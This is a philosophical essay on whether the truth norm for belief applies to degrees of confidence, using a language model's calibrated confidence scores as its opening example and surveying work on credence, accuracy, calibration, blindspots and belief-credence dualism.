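# Does the Truth Norm for Belief Apply to Degrees of Confidence, Including Those of Language Models?

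## Outright belief, degrees of confidence, and what it means for either to be right

Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, accept a *truth norm* for belief: a belief is correct if and only if the claim believed is true. The norm fits outright beliefs, which a person either has or lacks. But people are also more or less confident in claims, and philosophers and statisticians have long represented that confidence with numbers. Researchers who test AI language models do something similar when they obtain a number for a model's confidence in an answer. It is an open question whether the truth norm, or anything like it, applies to degrees of confidence.

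Suppose a language model answers ten factual questions with 70% confidence in each answer, and seven of the answers are right. The other three are clearly mistakes, but it is less clear whether the model's confidence in them was also wrong. One could argue that the model should not have been fairly sure of three falsehoods. One could also argue that 70% was exactly right, because it should lead people to expect seven right answers out of ten, and that it would have been too low if all ten had been right.

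### Belief, credence and the threshold between them

According to Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence*, a person who believes a claim takes the world to be as the claim describes it. On the traditional picture, one can believe a proposition, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment. Belief in this sense has no degrees and is called *outright belief*. For example, someone who believes that the shop closes at six will set out by half past five, and will say "six" if a neighbour asks when it closes.

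Two outright beliefs can differ in strength. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but is much surer of the first, and puts the two at about 0.9999 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A number on this scale is a *credence*, a thinker's degree of confidence in a proposition. Someone can also have a credence in a proposition without believing it. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum gives the example of a summer's day with no classes to teach, when Titelbaum is more confident than not of going to the office tomorrow but does not yet believe it.

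Philosophers often call credences "degrees of belief", but Titelbaum is wary of the phrase because it suggests that a credence is a kind of ordinary belief. Titelbaum treats the two more like members of one family, which also includes certainty and suspension of judgment. This matters because if a credence were simply a kind of belief, the truth norm would apply to it without further argument.

Huber, in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, describes a traditional way of measuring credence through betting. If Sophia's credence that it will be sunny in Vienna tomorrow is 0.52, then, other things being equal, she will pay at most 52 cents for a bet that returns one euro if it is sunny and nothing if it is not. Huber treats this as a measurement, not a definition, because Sophia may sensibly accept a bet for a few euros and refuse one at the same odds for half a million, even though she is equally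 confident about the weather in both cases. It is even less settled what such a number represents for a language model. Researchers can get a number out of the model, but it takes an argument to show that the number is a credence, so here a model's "confidence" means only the number.

The simplest proposal connects outright belief to credence by a threshold, usually well above one half but short of 1. Philosophers call this idea *Lockean*, after John Locke, and use the name for two claims. The descriptive claim is that believing something outright just is having a credence in it above the threshold, so nobody can believe something while having a low credence in it. The normative claim is that one ought to believe something if and only if one has a rational high credence in it, so belief with low credence is possible but irrational. Titelbaum uses "Lockean thesis" for the descriptive claim,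 while Jackson reserves it for the normative one.

On the descriptive claim, what a person believes depends partly on where the threshold lies. Jackson mentions a threshold of about 0.618, which Shear and Fitelson proposed for rational belief and which one could also adopt for belief as such. Suppose a person in the model's place has a credence of 0.7 in each of ten answers. If the threshold is 0.618, she believes all ten, and three of her beliefs are incorrect by the truth norm. If it is 0.9, she believes none of them, so a norm for outright belief doesn't apply. Her confidence is the same in both cases. It would be odd if the merit of that confidence depended entirely on where philosophers set the threshold for the word "belief".

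The threshold proposal has well-known problems of its own. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win. The reasonable credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, a person with reasonable credences believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that some ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold to any value below 1 does not help, because a larger lottery brings the problem back. An author is in much the same position if she believes every claim in her book but also believes, from long experience, that the book must contain an error.

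The lottery also bears on the truth norm. Someone who gives each ticket a 0.99 chance of losing knows in advance that one of her hundred high credences is in a falsehood. It is hard to see what she should do about it, because she cannot tell which one it is, and lowering all of them would make her less confident than her evidence warrants.

A different problem comes from a case that Jackson takes from Lara Buchak's *Belief, credence, and norms* (2014). You return to a seminar room and find that your phone has been stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and your only evidence about which of them took it is a statistic, stipulated for the example, that men are ten times likelier than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should then be about 0.91. Many philosophers, including Buchak, deny that you should *believe* he did it, because nothing you know points to him in particular.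 Buchak concludes that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence. If she is right, no threshold will convert credence into belief.

Some defenders of the threshold deny that a person who rationally believes each of several things must rationally believe all of them together. Others raise the threshold to certainty, but must then explain how anyone believes that it will be sunny tomorrow. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that there is any ungraded belief, even though the word "belief" is ungraded. All of these views leave open whether a truth norm applies to credences. The question is more pressing on Schwarz's view, because without ungraded belief, credences would be all that a truth norm could govern.

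Some philosophers hold that a credence of 0.9 in rain is just an outright belief that the probability of rain is 0.9. The truth norm would then apply directly, but to the claim about probability, so the belief could be correct even if it didn't rain. Titelbaum objects that young children can be more or less confident of things without having any concept of probability, and that no single notion of probability seems to suit every proposition a person might be more or less sure of. He reports that most theorists now treat the number as part of the attitude, not part of its content.

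### Four ways to assess an attitude

People say that a belief or a forecast was "right" in several senses, and at least four of them matter for the ten answers.

The first is *correct*, the word in the truth norm. Fassio (2011) notes in *Belief, Correctness and Normativity* that we ordinarily say someone is wrong when she believes something that turns out to be false. Correctness in this sense applies to one belief at a time and has no degrees. How it applies to credences is much less obvious. By convention, a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0, so a credence of 0.7 matches neither. If a correct credence had to match the truth value exactly, the person with ten credences of 0.7 would be wrong all ten times, including on the seven answers that were right.

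*Accuracy*, by contrast, is closeness to the truth value. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, contrasts outright beliefs, for which "a miss is as good as a mile", with credences, for which closeness counts. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone who *guesses* that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten turns at bat is just as wrong if the player gets three as if he gets ten. For someone who *estimates* two hits, three is a much better result than ten. An estimate can be sensible even if it is a number of hits no player could get, such as 3.27. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, so a credence of 0.7 is more accurate if the proposition is true than if it is false. This applies even to a single credence, though some scores, such as the Brier score, can combine the results for many.

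Whether an attitude is *justified* depends on the evidence behind it. *What is justified credence?* (2018) begins with two people, Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has looked at today's weather and remembers that about nine in ten days like it were followed by a sunny day. Halim simply likes the sun. Their credences will be equally accurate whatever the weather, but only Aafira's seems justified, even if it rains tomorrow. Justification, like correctness and accuracy, can be assessed for a single attitude, but two people can share an attitude that is justified for only one of them.

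Finally, a set of credences is *calibrated* when the proportion of true propositions at each level of confidence equals that level, so that seven in ten of the propositions held at 0.7 are true. This standard is useful only for sets, because a single proposition is either true or false, and its frequency of truth is therefore 1 or 0, neither of which matches a credence of 0.7. The model's ten answers are perfectly calibrated as a set, but it makes no sense to ask whether its confidence in each of the three false ones was calibrated.

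Calibration can be applied to a single credence indirectly, by assessing the process that produced it. *What is justified credence?* describes an account by Jeff Dunn on which a process for forming credences is reliable if the credences it produces, in the actual situation and in nearby possible ones, are well calibrated. For example, a process that yields only credences of 0.6 and 0.7 is reliable if, across these situations, 60% of the propositions it assigns 0.6 are true and 70% of those it assigns 0.7 are true. A single credence could then count as reliable because a reliable process produced it. But any credence is the product of many processes, described more or less narrowly, and some may be well calibrated when others are not, so whether the credence counts as reliable depends on which description one picks.

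These standards can conflict. Suppose the model had put 90% on each of its seven right answers and 50% on each of its three wrong ones. All ten figures would have been closer to the truth, but calibration would have been worse, because all of the answers at 90% were right and none of those at 50% were. Joyce rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy largely because of cases like this. Confidence can also be well calibrated without being justified, as it would be if Halim lived in a town where nine days in ten are sunny and forecast a 90% chance of sun every morning out of optimism alone.

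In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the proportion of answers that are right. By that measure, the model in our case has an accuracy of 70%, and it would have the same 70% if it had claimed to be certain of all ten answers. In the philosophical sense, claiming certainty would change its accuracy, because seven of its confidence figures would match the truth exactly and three would be as far from it as possible. Below, "accuracy" always has the philosophical sense, and *share correct* means the proportion of right answers.

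### Two questions

Whether a credence must be correct to be good is a philosophical question. "Good" here means having overall epistemic merit, which may have many ingredients. Joyce, who gives accuracy the central place in his argument, still calls it "only one virtue among many", and lists others, such as being informative, simple, coherent and well justified. Anyone who thinks correctness is necessary has to say what a correct credence of 0.7 would be, while anyone who denies this has to explain what makes a credence of 0.7 in a falsehood acceptable when an outright belief in the same falsehood would be a mistake.

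Philosophers have approached this question in different ways. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods, and whose colleagues are Bayesians, who think about belief in terms of credences and the laws of probability. They tell her that if she has credences of 0.9 and 0.7 in two propositions and one or both turn out false, she was neither right nor wrong. Easwaran does not side with them. He takes outright belief as basic and tries to explain credences as a summary of a person's whole pattern of beliefs. Engel (2018), in *The Doxastic Zoo*, counts credences among the "strange bedfellows" of belief, and holds that most of these bedfellows have no correctness conditions. Wedgwood, in *Measuring Beliefs’ Incorrectness*, asks how to measure a *degree* of incorrectness. If that idea extends to credences, then a credence of 0.7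 in a falsehood is somewhat incorrect, and presumably so is a credence of 0.7 in a truth, though less so.

The other question is whether the calibration tests that researchers run on language models assume that correctness is necessary. The tests do depend on truth, because researchers can't calculate how often a model is right when it gives answers with 70% confidence without first deciding which of those answers are right. But a test can use those verdicts to count a frequency without treating each confident falsehood as a defect in the confidence. In the ten-answer case, the three falsehoods are part of what makes the result perfect. The two questions may therefore have different answers. A philosopher could hold that any confidence in a falsehood is to some extent a mistake, and still find that a calibration test does not measure that kind of mistake.

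## The truth norm for outright belief

According to the truth norm, a belief in any proposition *p* is correct if and only if *p* is true. Even for outright belief, philosophers disagree about what this norm requires and where it comes from.

In *Truth*, Whiting says that it is correct to believe that Steinbeck wrote *East of Eden* and incorrect to believe that Updike wrote *Cannery Row*. Nobody disputes these verdicts, but if "incorrect" is just another word for "false", the biconditional is trivial. To be more than trivial, it must have consequences for how people should think. Philosophers have stated these consequences in terms of what one *ought* to believe, what one *may* believe, and what it is *good* to believe.

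### Ought, may and good

The most demanding version of the truth norm is that one ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. Whiting explains in *Should I Believe the Truth?* that Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) attack both halves of this norm in *Does thought imply ought?* One half creates a duty to believe every truth, which nobody could fulfil. Some truths are too long for any human mind, such as the conjunction of all the facts about the size and mass of every grain of sand on the beaches of Cornwall. If "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to believe it.

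The other half is too weak. If *p* is false, it follows only that one has no duty to believe *p*, which is different from having a duty not to believe it. So this half of the norm doesn't prohibit believing a falsehood.

Whiting therefore replaces "ought" with "may", so that one may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. This forbids believing *p* when *p* is false, which the "ought" version did not do. If *p* is true, one may believe it but need not. He also thinks this is closer to how people use "correct". It is correct to move a rook horizontally in chess, but a player who moves a different piece has not made an error.

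Whiting's later *Truth* adds that having a false belief is wrong in a way that lacking a true one is not. Holly is wrong if she believes that Spielberg directed *Days of Heaven*, but she isn't wrong about anything if she has no idea that Ozu directed *Late Spring*. Whiting compares beliefs to maps. A London Transport map that puts Waterloo on the Victoria Line is a bad map, but a map of London is no worse for leaving out Chicago. The drawback of this version is that a person who believed nothing at all would comply with it perfectly.

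In *An Evaluative Norm for Belief* (2016), Michael-John Turp defends an evaluative norm, that we would do well to believe the truth. He argues that it handles the demandingness of truth and epistemic blame better than its rivals. This view has some appeal, because people can pass up something good without doing anything wrong. Greenberg and Cowie's *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative?* (2017) examines Conor McHugh's version, on which a belief that *p* is good if *p* is true and bad if *p* is false. This version doesn't imply a duty to believe every truth, unless one ought to do everything that would be good. Greenberg and Cowie reply that an "ought" norm can also avoid that duty if it covers only propositions towards which the person already has some attitude.

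"Good" in such a norm should mean good in one respect. If it meant good overall, the norm would make it true by definition that no false belief can be good overall, which is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

### Aim, function and norm

The truth norm is meant to bind every believer, unlike the rules of chess, which bind only people who are playing chess. Defenders of the norm usually explain this by saying that belief "aims at truth". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, philosophers understand this aim as an intention of the believer, a function of our cognitive processes, or a norm.

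David Velleman takes the slogan close to literally. According to Whiting, Velleman holds that a belief has the function of being true, because the processes that regulate it work in ways designed to make it true. On this view, a false belief is incorrect because it fails at its function, much as a clock does when it shows the wrong time, so the truth norm derives from the function of belief.

Ralph Wedgwood explains the aim of belief in terms of the truth norm. Beliefs, he points out, are not "little archers armed with little bows and arrows", so talk of their aim must be a metaphor for the norm. Whiting also takes the norm to be more basic, but thinks that people who accept it really do acquire the aim of believing only what is true. He denies that we could derive the norm from the aim. For example, Augustus may aim to gorge himself on chocolate, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason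 to. Engel (2007), in *Belief and Normativity*, holds that a normative tie to truth is part of what makes belief different from other attitudes.

The best-known argument that the truth norm is part of the concept of belief comes from Nishi Shah and Velleman. When a person asks herself whether to believe that it will rain, she immediately turns to whether it *will* rain. Whether the belief would be comforting makes no difference to her answer. Shah and Velleman explain this by saying that anyone who asks what to believe is using the concept of belief, and so takes the truth norm to apply to her. Wishful thinking still occurs, but outside conscious deliberation.

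Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, find a gap in this explanation. People often accept a standard but fail to live up to it, for example through weakness of will. For the norm to explain why deliberation *always* turns to the facts, accepting it would always have to move people to follow it, which is implausible. One could claim instead that deliberation *usually* turns to the facts, but an ordinary disposition to respond to evidence would explain that just as well.

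Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, raise a different problem for the "may" version, which they think is the only plausible one. Under this version, someone who has concluded that it will rain is only permitted to believe it. But in deliberation, that conclusion settles what she believes. So the version that best avoids the objection that the norm demands too much is badly suited to the main argument for having a norm.

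### Papineau's case against a special norm

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) accepts that the "may" version makes sense, but denies that it has any authority of its own. He argues that true beliefs are often valuable, but always for reasons that apply to other activities too. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but this doesn't prove that there are special norms of belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't prove that there are special norms of driving. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief about, say, the number of blades of grass on his lawn, if nothing moral, personal or aesthetic is at stake.

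Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. A simple test would reveal it, but John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have the disease, and never takes the test. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone. If belief had a special norm, John would presumably have some reason to take the test, and we would have to weigh that reason against his peace of mind. Papineau doubts that this weighing makes sense, since it is hard to say how bad a purely epistemic offence is.

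One might reply that we would still call John's belief incorrect and unjustified. Papineau answers with a comparison to chess. When a player doesn't care about winning and a win would badly distress her opponent, a move can still be the best on the board, but that doesn't mean she ought to make it.

Papineau also rejects appeals to function. He agrees that beliefs have the biological function of fitting the world, but he says this is only a fact about what natural selection and similar processes favoured in the past. Selection also favoured hormones that make people aggressive in competition, and nobody concludes that people ought to be aggressive. He doesn't think it helps to define belief by sensitivity to a truth norm either. He imagines "schmelievers", whose mental states track the world and guide action just as beliefs do, but who recognise no general requirement that these states be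 true. He thinks schmelievers do nothing wrong if they are mistaken when nothing else of value is at stake.

Papineau makes a good case that a false belief need not give anyone a reason to do anything about it. But he leaves in place the standard that makes the belief incorrect. A chess move can be a blunder even if the player has every reason to lose, and John has got something wrong even if he is happier for it. So we can ask whether credences have a standard of correctness without first settling whether that standard gives anyone a reason to act.

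### Whether a false belief can be good

Under the truth norm, a belief is correct only if it is true. A further claim is that only correct beliefs are good, so that no false belief could have epistemic merit overall. The two claims are easy to confuse because people call a belief "wrong" both when it is false and when somebody should not have formed it.

Suppose Rosa believes the shop will close at six today, because the sign on the door gives that time and has always been right before. Unknown to her, the owner has decided to close at five. Tom believes the shop will close at five, but only because five is his lucky number. By the truth norm, Rosa's belief is incorrect and Tom's is correct. But Rosa would still be the better person to ask about other shops' closing times, because her way of forming beliefs is more reliable.

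In *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, Raleigh considers a principle that makes such cases count against the truth norm. If evidence for a truth makes it permissible to believe that truth, equally good evidence for a falsehood should make it permissible to believe the falsehood. Rosa relied on the same sign yesterday, when the shop did close at six. It seems unfair to say she was allowed to trust it then but not today.

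Raleigh answers that two norms apply to a believer. The *objective* norm depends on the facts, and she breaks it whenever she believes a falsehood. The *subjective* norm depends on her evidence, and she breaks it only when she believes something without adequate evidence. Following John Pollock, Raleigh holds that we use a subjective norm to evaluate the person and an objective norm to evaluate what she does. Morality has the same structure. Someone with excellent evidence that an action is permissible may still act wrongly, and we excuse her while still judging the action wrong. Rosa satisfies the subjective norm but breaks the objective one, and Tom does the reverse.

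Rosa also doesn't have to divide her attention between the two norms, since she can try to believe truths only by following her evidence. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that a truth norm can't guide anyone, because a person would have to settle whether *p* is true before she knew what the norm required. Papineau replies, in line with Raleigh's view, that someone who wants to avoid error can adopt rules she can check, such as believing a claim only if her informants are experts.

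Some philosophers want only one kind of norm. Littlejohn (2018), in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*, uses "subjectivists" for those who hold that every real norm of belief concerns the thinker's own mental life. On their view, Rosa has broken no norm. Littlejohn himself takes a justified attitude to be one that is proper or permitted. Anyone who combined that definition with Whiting's "may" norm would have to say that Rosa's belief was not justified, though she might have a good excuse for it. This would tie goodness closely to correctness, but it would mean that Rosa had a justified belief yesterday and lacks one today, after reading the same sign in the same way.

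It seems more natural to say that Rosa's belief has both a real defect and considerable merit. The defect is real because, when she finds the door locked, she will give up the belief and admit she was wrong, however good the sign was as evidence. But the truth norm alone does not show that this defect outweighs everything else. That conclusion needs the extra premise that no amount of justification can make up for falsehood, and Rosa's case makes that premise look doubtful.

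### The blindspot objection

Bykvist and Hattiangadi have another objection to the "ought" version that does not depend on the limits of human memory. Suppose that Ana works in a room without windows and has not noticed that it has started to rain. If she said "It is raining and I do not believe that it is", she would be right, so the "ought" version implies that she ought to believe it. But she cannot have a true belief in it, because she would have to believe that it is raining, which would make the second part false. Following Roy Sorensen, philosophers call consistent propositions like this one *blindspots*.

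The problem is more than practical, because Bykvist and Hattiangadi hold that a person has an obligation to do something only if she can do it while she still has the obligation, and Ana can't. *Should I Believe All the Truths* (Greenberg 2018) explains that the obligation to believe a true blindspot ends as soon as one believes it. Wedgwood suggested limiting the norm to propositions that a person considers. That handles the grains of sand, since nobody could consider them all at once, but it doesn't help with Ana's blindspot, which she can easily consider.

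One could instead limit the norm to propositions that a person can believe truly. *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts* (Podlaskowski, 2010) sets out Bykvist and Hattiangadi's objection to this. Ana could truly believe that it is raining, and she could separately truly believe that she does not believe it is raining. Since both propositions are true, she ought to believe each of them. It then seems that she ought to believe them together, which means believing the blindspot. But she also ought not to believe the blindspot, because she cannot believe it truly.

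Podlaskowski blocks the argument by allowing the step from the two parts to the whole only if a person could truly believe the whole. He notes that Henry Kyburg rejected a similar step in response to the lottery problem. Ana still has two duties that she cannot carry out together, but Podlaskowski suggests that duties like these may give way to others, such as the duty to keep one's beliefs consistent.

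Raleigh's simpler reply is to give up the duty to believe truths and keep only the prohibition. One ought not to believe *p* if and only if *p* is false. Ana can always comply, because she can always refrain from believing something. While the blindspot is true, the norm's only requirement concerning it is that she not believe its negation, which is that either it is not raining or she believes that it is.

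This norm is equivalent to Whiting's "may" version, and it has an odd result. The blindspot is true, so Ana may believe it, but if she does, it becomes false and she may no longer believe it. Whiting admitted that there was something "rather fishy" about such a permission and proposed excluding blindspots from the norm, but he later thought the exclusion looked ad hoc.

Raleigh accepts the result and attributes it to the proposition. He imagines someone who comes to believe that it is raining at the moment the rain stops. Her belief violates the norm, though it would have satisfied it a moment earlier, and nobody would think the norm defective for that reason. In Ana's case, her own belief changes the facts, but whether it satisfies the norm still depends only on whether the proposition is true. Ana can also work out in advance that the belief would be false if she formed it, so she knows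 enough to avoid it.

An evaluative norm also handles the case, because the belief Ana would end up with is false and therefore bad. But Greenberg and Cowie show that a norm about what one ought to believe can handle it too. If a person ought to believe *p* when she would thereby have a true belief, Ana has no duty to believe the blindspot. But suppose a tennis player will win if she believes that she will win, and lose if she believes that she will lose. Either belief would be true, so under this norm she ought to have both. To avoid this, one can add that *p* must already be true before she believes it. McHugh objects that a norm with so many clauses is too complex to guide anyone, but Greenberg and Cowie do not accept that this gives the evaluative norm an advantage.

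The objection defeats an unqualified duty to believe whatever is true, but it does not defeat the prohibition on false belief. The prohibition is the part of the norm that matters most for credences, since the puzzling case is confidence in something false. Beliefs about one's own attitudes raise a further problem, because changing one's credence can change whether a proposition about that credence is true.

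### What a norm for credences would have to preserve

Engel associates the truth norm with outright belief and the Bayesian conception of evidence with degrees of belief, and he calls the relation between the two notoriously problematic. Wedgwood (2013), in *The Right Thing to Believe*, is more optimistic and maintains that the truth norm can be developed to cover partial beliefs as well as full ones. If it could not, that would be a reason to doubt that an outright belief is just a high credence.

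Guessing offers some support for extending the truth norm to degrees of confidence. Raleigh applies his prohibition to guessing almost unchanged, so that one objectively ought not to guess that *p* if and only if *p* is false. Someone who guesses which number a friend is thinking of may have almost no confidence in her answer, but the guess will still be right or wrong, so low confidence alone does not exempt an attitude from a truth norm. But a guesser commits herself to one answer. A person with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain also has, if her credences are coherent, a credence of 0.3 that it won't, and she need not have committed herself to either.

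Any extension of the norm to her would have to keep two features of the original. The first is that whether an attitude is correct depends on how the world is. Rosa's belief was incorrect because of when the shop closed, whatever the sign said. If a credence were correct whenever it fit the evidence, "correct" would just mean "justified", and we would no longer be applying the truth norm.

The other is that a reasonable thinker can fail. Rosa did everything she could have been asked to do and still got the closing time wrong. If careful reasoning guaranteed a correct credence, credences would have no counterpart to her mistake. But failure must not be inevitable either. Rosa had a real chance of being right, whereas a credence of 0.7 could never be correct if it had to match the truth value exactly.

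## Whether high confidence in a falsehood is a mistake

Rosa was wrong about the shop because she believed outright that it would close at six. If she had only been 99% confident, it is less clear that she would have been wrong about anything. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that a credence short of certainty cannot be incorrect. Others think it can, because they regard a credence as a belief about how probable something is.

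### The correctness objection

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, discuss a case from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. A person has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition *p*, which turns out to be false, and someone taunts her for having been wrong. She could reasonably reply that she "took no stand about whether p is true or false", since she only gave *p* a high probability and gave its negation some probability too.

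Fantl and McGrath use the case to argue against the view that belief is credence above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.98, this person believed *p*. Anyone who believes a falsehood is wrong about it, but she does not seem to have been wrong. So it seems that she did not believe *p* and that high credence is not enough for belief.

On a natural reading, Fantl and McGrath reduce belief to credence above a threshold that rises when more is at stake. Suppose Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter. Another sandwich, which looks the same, contains peanut butter. Sarah can offer the one on the right to a friend with no allergies, but she should not give it to a nephew whom peanuts could kill. Her evidence and her credence are the same in both cases. If the threshold moves, that credence can amount to belief when she is serving her friend but not when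 she is serving her nephew.

Ross and Schroeder reply that moving the threshold does not help with the taunt. A person whose credence of 0.99 is above the threshold can still say that she took no stand, and that she only gave *p* a probability that happened to be high enough to act on. They then argue for a general conclusion:

1. If a person is wrong about whether *p*, what makes her wrong cannot be an attitude that acknowledges, or commits her to acknowledging, that *p* may be false.
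2. A credence below 1 in *p* involves a credence above 0 in its negation, or at least commits her to one, and so commits her to acknowledging that *p* may be false.
3. Therefore, a credence below 1 in a falsehood is never what makes a person wrong.

A false belief, by contrast, always makes a person wrong about the matter. So no credence below 1 can be a belief, wherever the threshold for belief lies. The argument concerns what a credence *commits* someone to because people's credences are not always coherent. Someone might be 99% confident of rain without having considered how likely it is to stay dry, but the laws of probability still commit her to a 1% credence that it will stay dry.

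This leaves credence 1, which some philosophers identify with belief. But Jackson, in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, describes a bet that makes this hard to accept. You win a dollar if a proposition is true, and face torture for the rest of your life if it is false. According to decision theory, a person with credence 1 in the proposition should take the bet, yet many people would refuse it even for 1 + 1 = 2. Jackson also suggests that credence 1 may not amount to taking a stand. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. Timothy Williamson has argued that the probability that it lands heads every time is 0, so one should have credence 1 that it won't. But an endless run of heads is possible, and it may be reasonable to withhold belief that it won't happen.

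### Belief as a disposition to treat something as true

Ross and Schroeder think that belief and credence have different roles. In their example, a man called Renzo will be fined $5 unless he returns a DVD within twenty minutes. An express train costs $3 and will get him to the store in time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of going past his stop, in which case he will have to pay the fine. The cheaper train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

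Renzo has ignored many things that could go wrong. For example, the scanner at the station might reject his ticket, and he would have to buy another. He isn't certain that this won't happen, but the store would close before he could work through every such possibility. So he *treats it as true* that the scanner will accept his ticket: he compares the trains as he would supposing that it will.

According to Ross and Schroeder, believing something is at least partly an automatic disposition to treat it as true when reasoning. The disposition can be overridden when a mistake would obviously have bad consequences. When Sarah's nephew comes to lunch, she can go on believing that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter, but she stops relying on that belief and gives him tuna.

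No credence below 1 guarantees this disposition. Suppose Renzo puts the chance that his ticket will be rejected at 1 in 10,000 and includes it in his calculation. The expected costs become $4.5002 for the cheaper train and $3.0003 for the express, so he makes the same choice. His credence that the scanner will accept his ticket is also the same, but he no longer treats this as true. Ross and Schroeder imagine someone who treats propositions as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but who takes the alternatives into account when he is surer than that. If belief requires the disposition, such a person could lose a belief by becoming more confident.

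The account also explains why a false belief is a mistake. If Renzo ignored the possibility that the scanner would reject the ticket, and it does, he was reasoning about a situation that did not exist. If he instead gave rejection a probability of 1 in 10,000, he allowed for what happened and can fairly say that he was not wrong.

But people sometimes reason from things they know to be false. An engineer might calculate as if a cable weighed nothing without being wrong about its weight. Ross and Schroeder can answer that she does this deliberately and for one calculation, whereas a believer does it automatically. That seems right, but it means that the mistake in a false belief lies partly in reasoning from it by default, without having decided to pretend, and not just in reasoning from a falsehood.

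### How a defender of the threshold could reply

Matthew Lee and other philosophers who reduce belief to credence have to reject the correctness objection, unless they identify belief with credence 1. The objection's strength depends on what "wrong" means in it.

When the person with a credence of 0.99 denies that she was wrong, she might mean only that she was not unreasonable. But Rosa could say the same, since the sign on the shop door was good evidence, and she was still wrong about the closing time. So the objection can separate high credence from belief only if "wrong" means "incorrect".

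The person might instead mean that she never committed herself to *p*. On the threshold view, however, a high enough credence *is* a commitment to *p*, so she is mistaken about her own state of mind, as people often are about what they believe. We would need an independent reason to think belief is more than high credence before we could take her word for it.

Ross and Schroeder offer such a reason: her credence acknowledges that *p* may be false. But ordinary believers acknowledge this about their beliefs too. Rosa would have admitted, if asked, that the owner might have changed the hours, and an author can believe every claim in her book while expecting that one of them is mistaken. Such believers are still wrong when what they believe is false, so admitting that one might be wrong isn't enough to prevent one from being wrong.

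Ross and Schroeder could answer that Rosa's admission is separate from her belief, whereas leaving 1% for the alternative is part of having a credence of 0.99. This is a real difference if Rosa has two attitudes, one that includes the admission and one that doesn't. But a defender of the threshold thinks she has only one. The general argument will therefore mostly persuade people who already think belief is more than confidence.

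Comparing two cases may support the objection better. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery and is 99% confident that it will lose. If it wins, she can say that she always knew it might, and few people would insist that she had been wrong. Now suppose she is also 99% confident that her car is where she parked it, but someone has towed it. If she said that she had taken no stand on where the car was, it would sound like an excuse. Her credence was the same in both cases, so the credence does not seem to be what made her wrong about the car.

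### Belief and credence as two attitudes

An obvious explanation is that she had a belief about the car and no belief about the ticket. In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson (2019) defends a view that allows for this, *belief-credence dualism*, which holds that people have both beliefs and credences and that neither reduces to the other. The truth norm can then apply to her belief about the car without applying to either credence.

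Jackson argues that a high credence cannot do everything that a belief does. Beliefs let people take a stand on what the world is like, which the person in Fantl and McGrath's case says she did not do. They also simplify reasoning, as Renzo's did. And people rely on beliefs when they praise or blame each other. In Buchak's case of the stolen phone, for example, the statistics do not seem enough to blame Jake. Buchak argues in *Belief, credence, and norms* that even an ideally rational person would need beliefs for this purpose, if our traditional understanding of responsibility is correct.

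Mark Kaplan has asked why anyone would need both beliefs and credences. Beliefs are superfluous if they lead to the same actions as credences, and if they lead to different actions, we should follow the credences, because they take small probabilities into account. Dualists can reply that people don't have time to use their credences for every decision. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, give the example of someone who sees a colleague's coat and tells a friend that the colleague is in the office. If the police wanted a list of everyone who was in the office on the day of a murder, she would say only that she was fairly confident the colleague was there. She can rely on her belief when little depends on it and use her credence when precision matters.

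If belief and credence are separate, it is natural to ask how far apart they can be. Jackson discusses a case from Martin Smith in which a bus hits someone, and a witness who is 85% reliable says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You then learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town that day. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the bus was theirs is

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.23.

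Smith thinks that you may still believe the witness. If you do, and the bus belonged to another company, your belief is incorrect even though you were 77% confident of the truth. Many people will find it irrational to believe something while being 77% confident that it is false. But a dualist doesn't have to accept this combination, because belief and credence can be distinct even if people only ever believe things in which they have a high credence.

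Dualism explains what is wrong in the car case but provides no standard for credences. If the truth norm applies only to beliefs, credences either need a different standard or need none.

### Credence as a belief about probability

If credences were beliefs about probability, the truth norm would apply to them directly. Moon and Jackson set out a version of this view that also covers inexact credences. On this version, having a high credence in rain is believing that rain is likely. Of the two, only Moon holds the view, but Jackson, a dualist, agrees that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

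One attraction of the view is that it needs only one basic attitude. It also explains why it sounds contradictory to say that Fred is confident that it will rain but doesn't believe that rain is likely. On this view, the person who said she took no stand took none on whether *p* was true, but she did take one on how likely *p* was, and she could have been wrong about that.

To apply the truth norm to her, we need to know what "likely" means. Moon and Jackson discuss David Christensen's example of someone with a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. Suppose this credence is a belief that the probability of his cheating is 0.4. If "probability" means the person's own degree of confidence, the belief is about that person rather than about Jocko. If it means a frequency, the belief is that cheating occurred in four out of ten cases of some kind, and the person may never have thought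 about any such kind.

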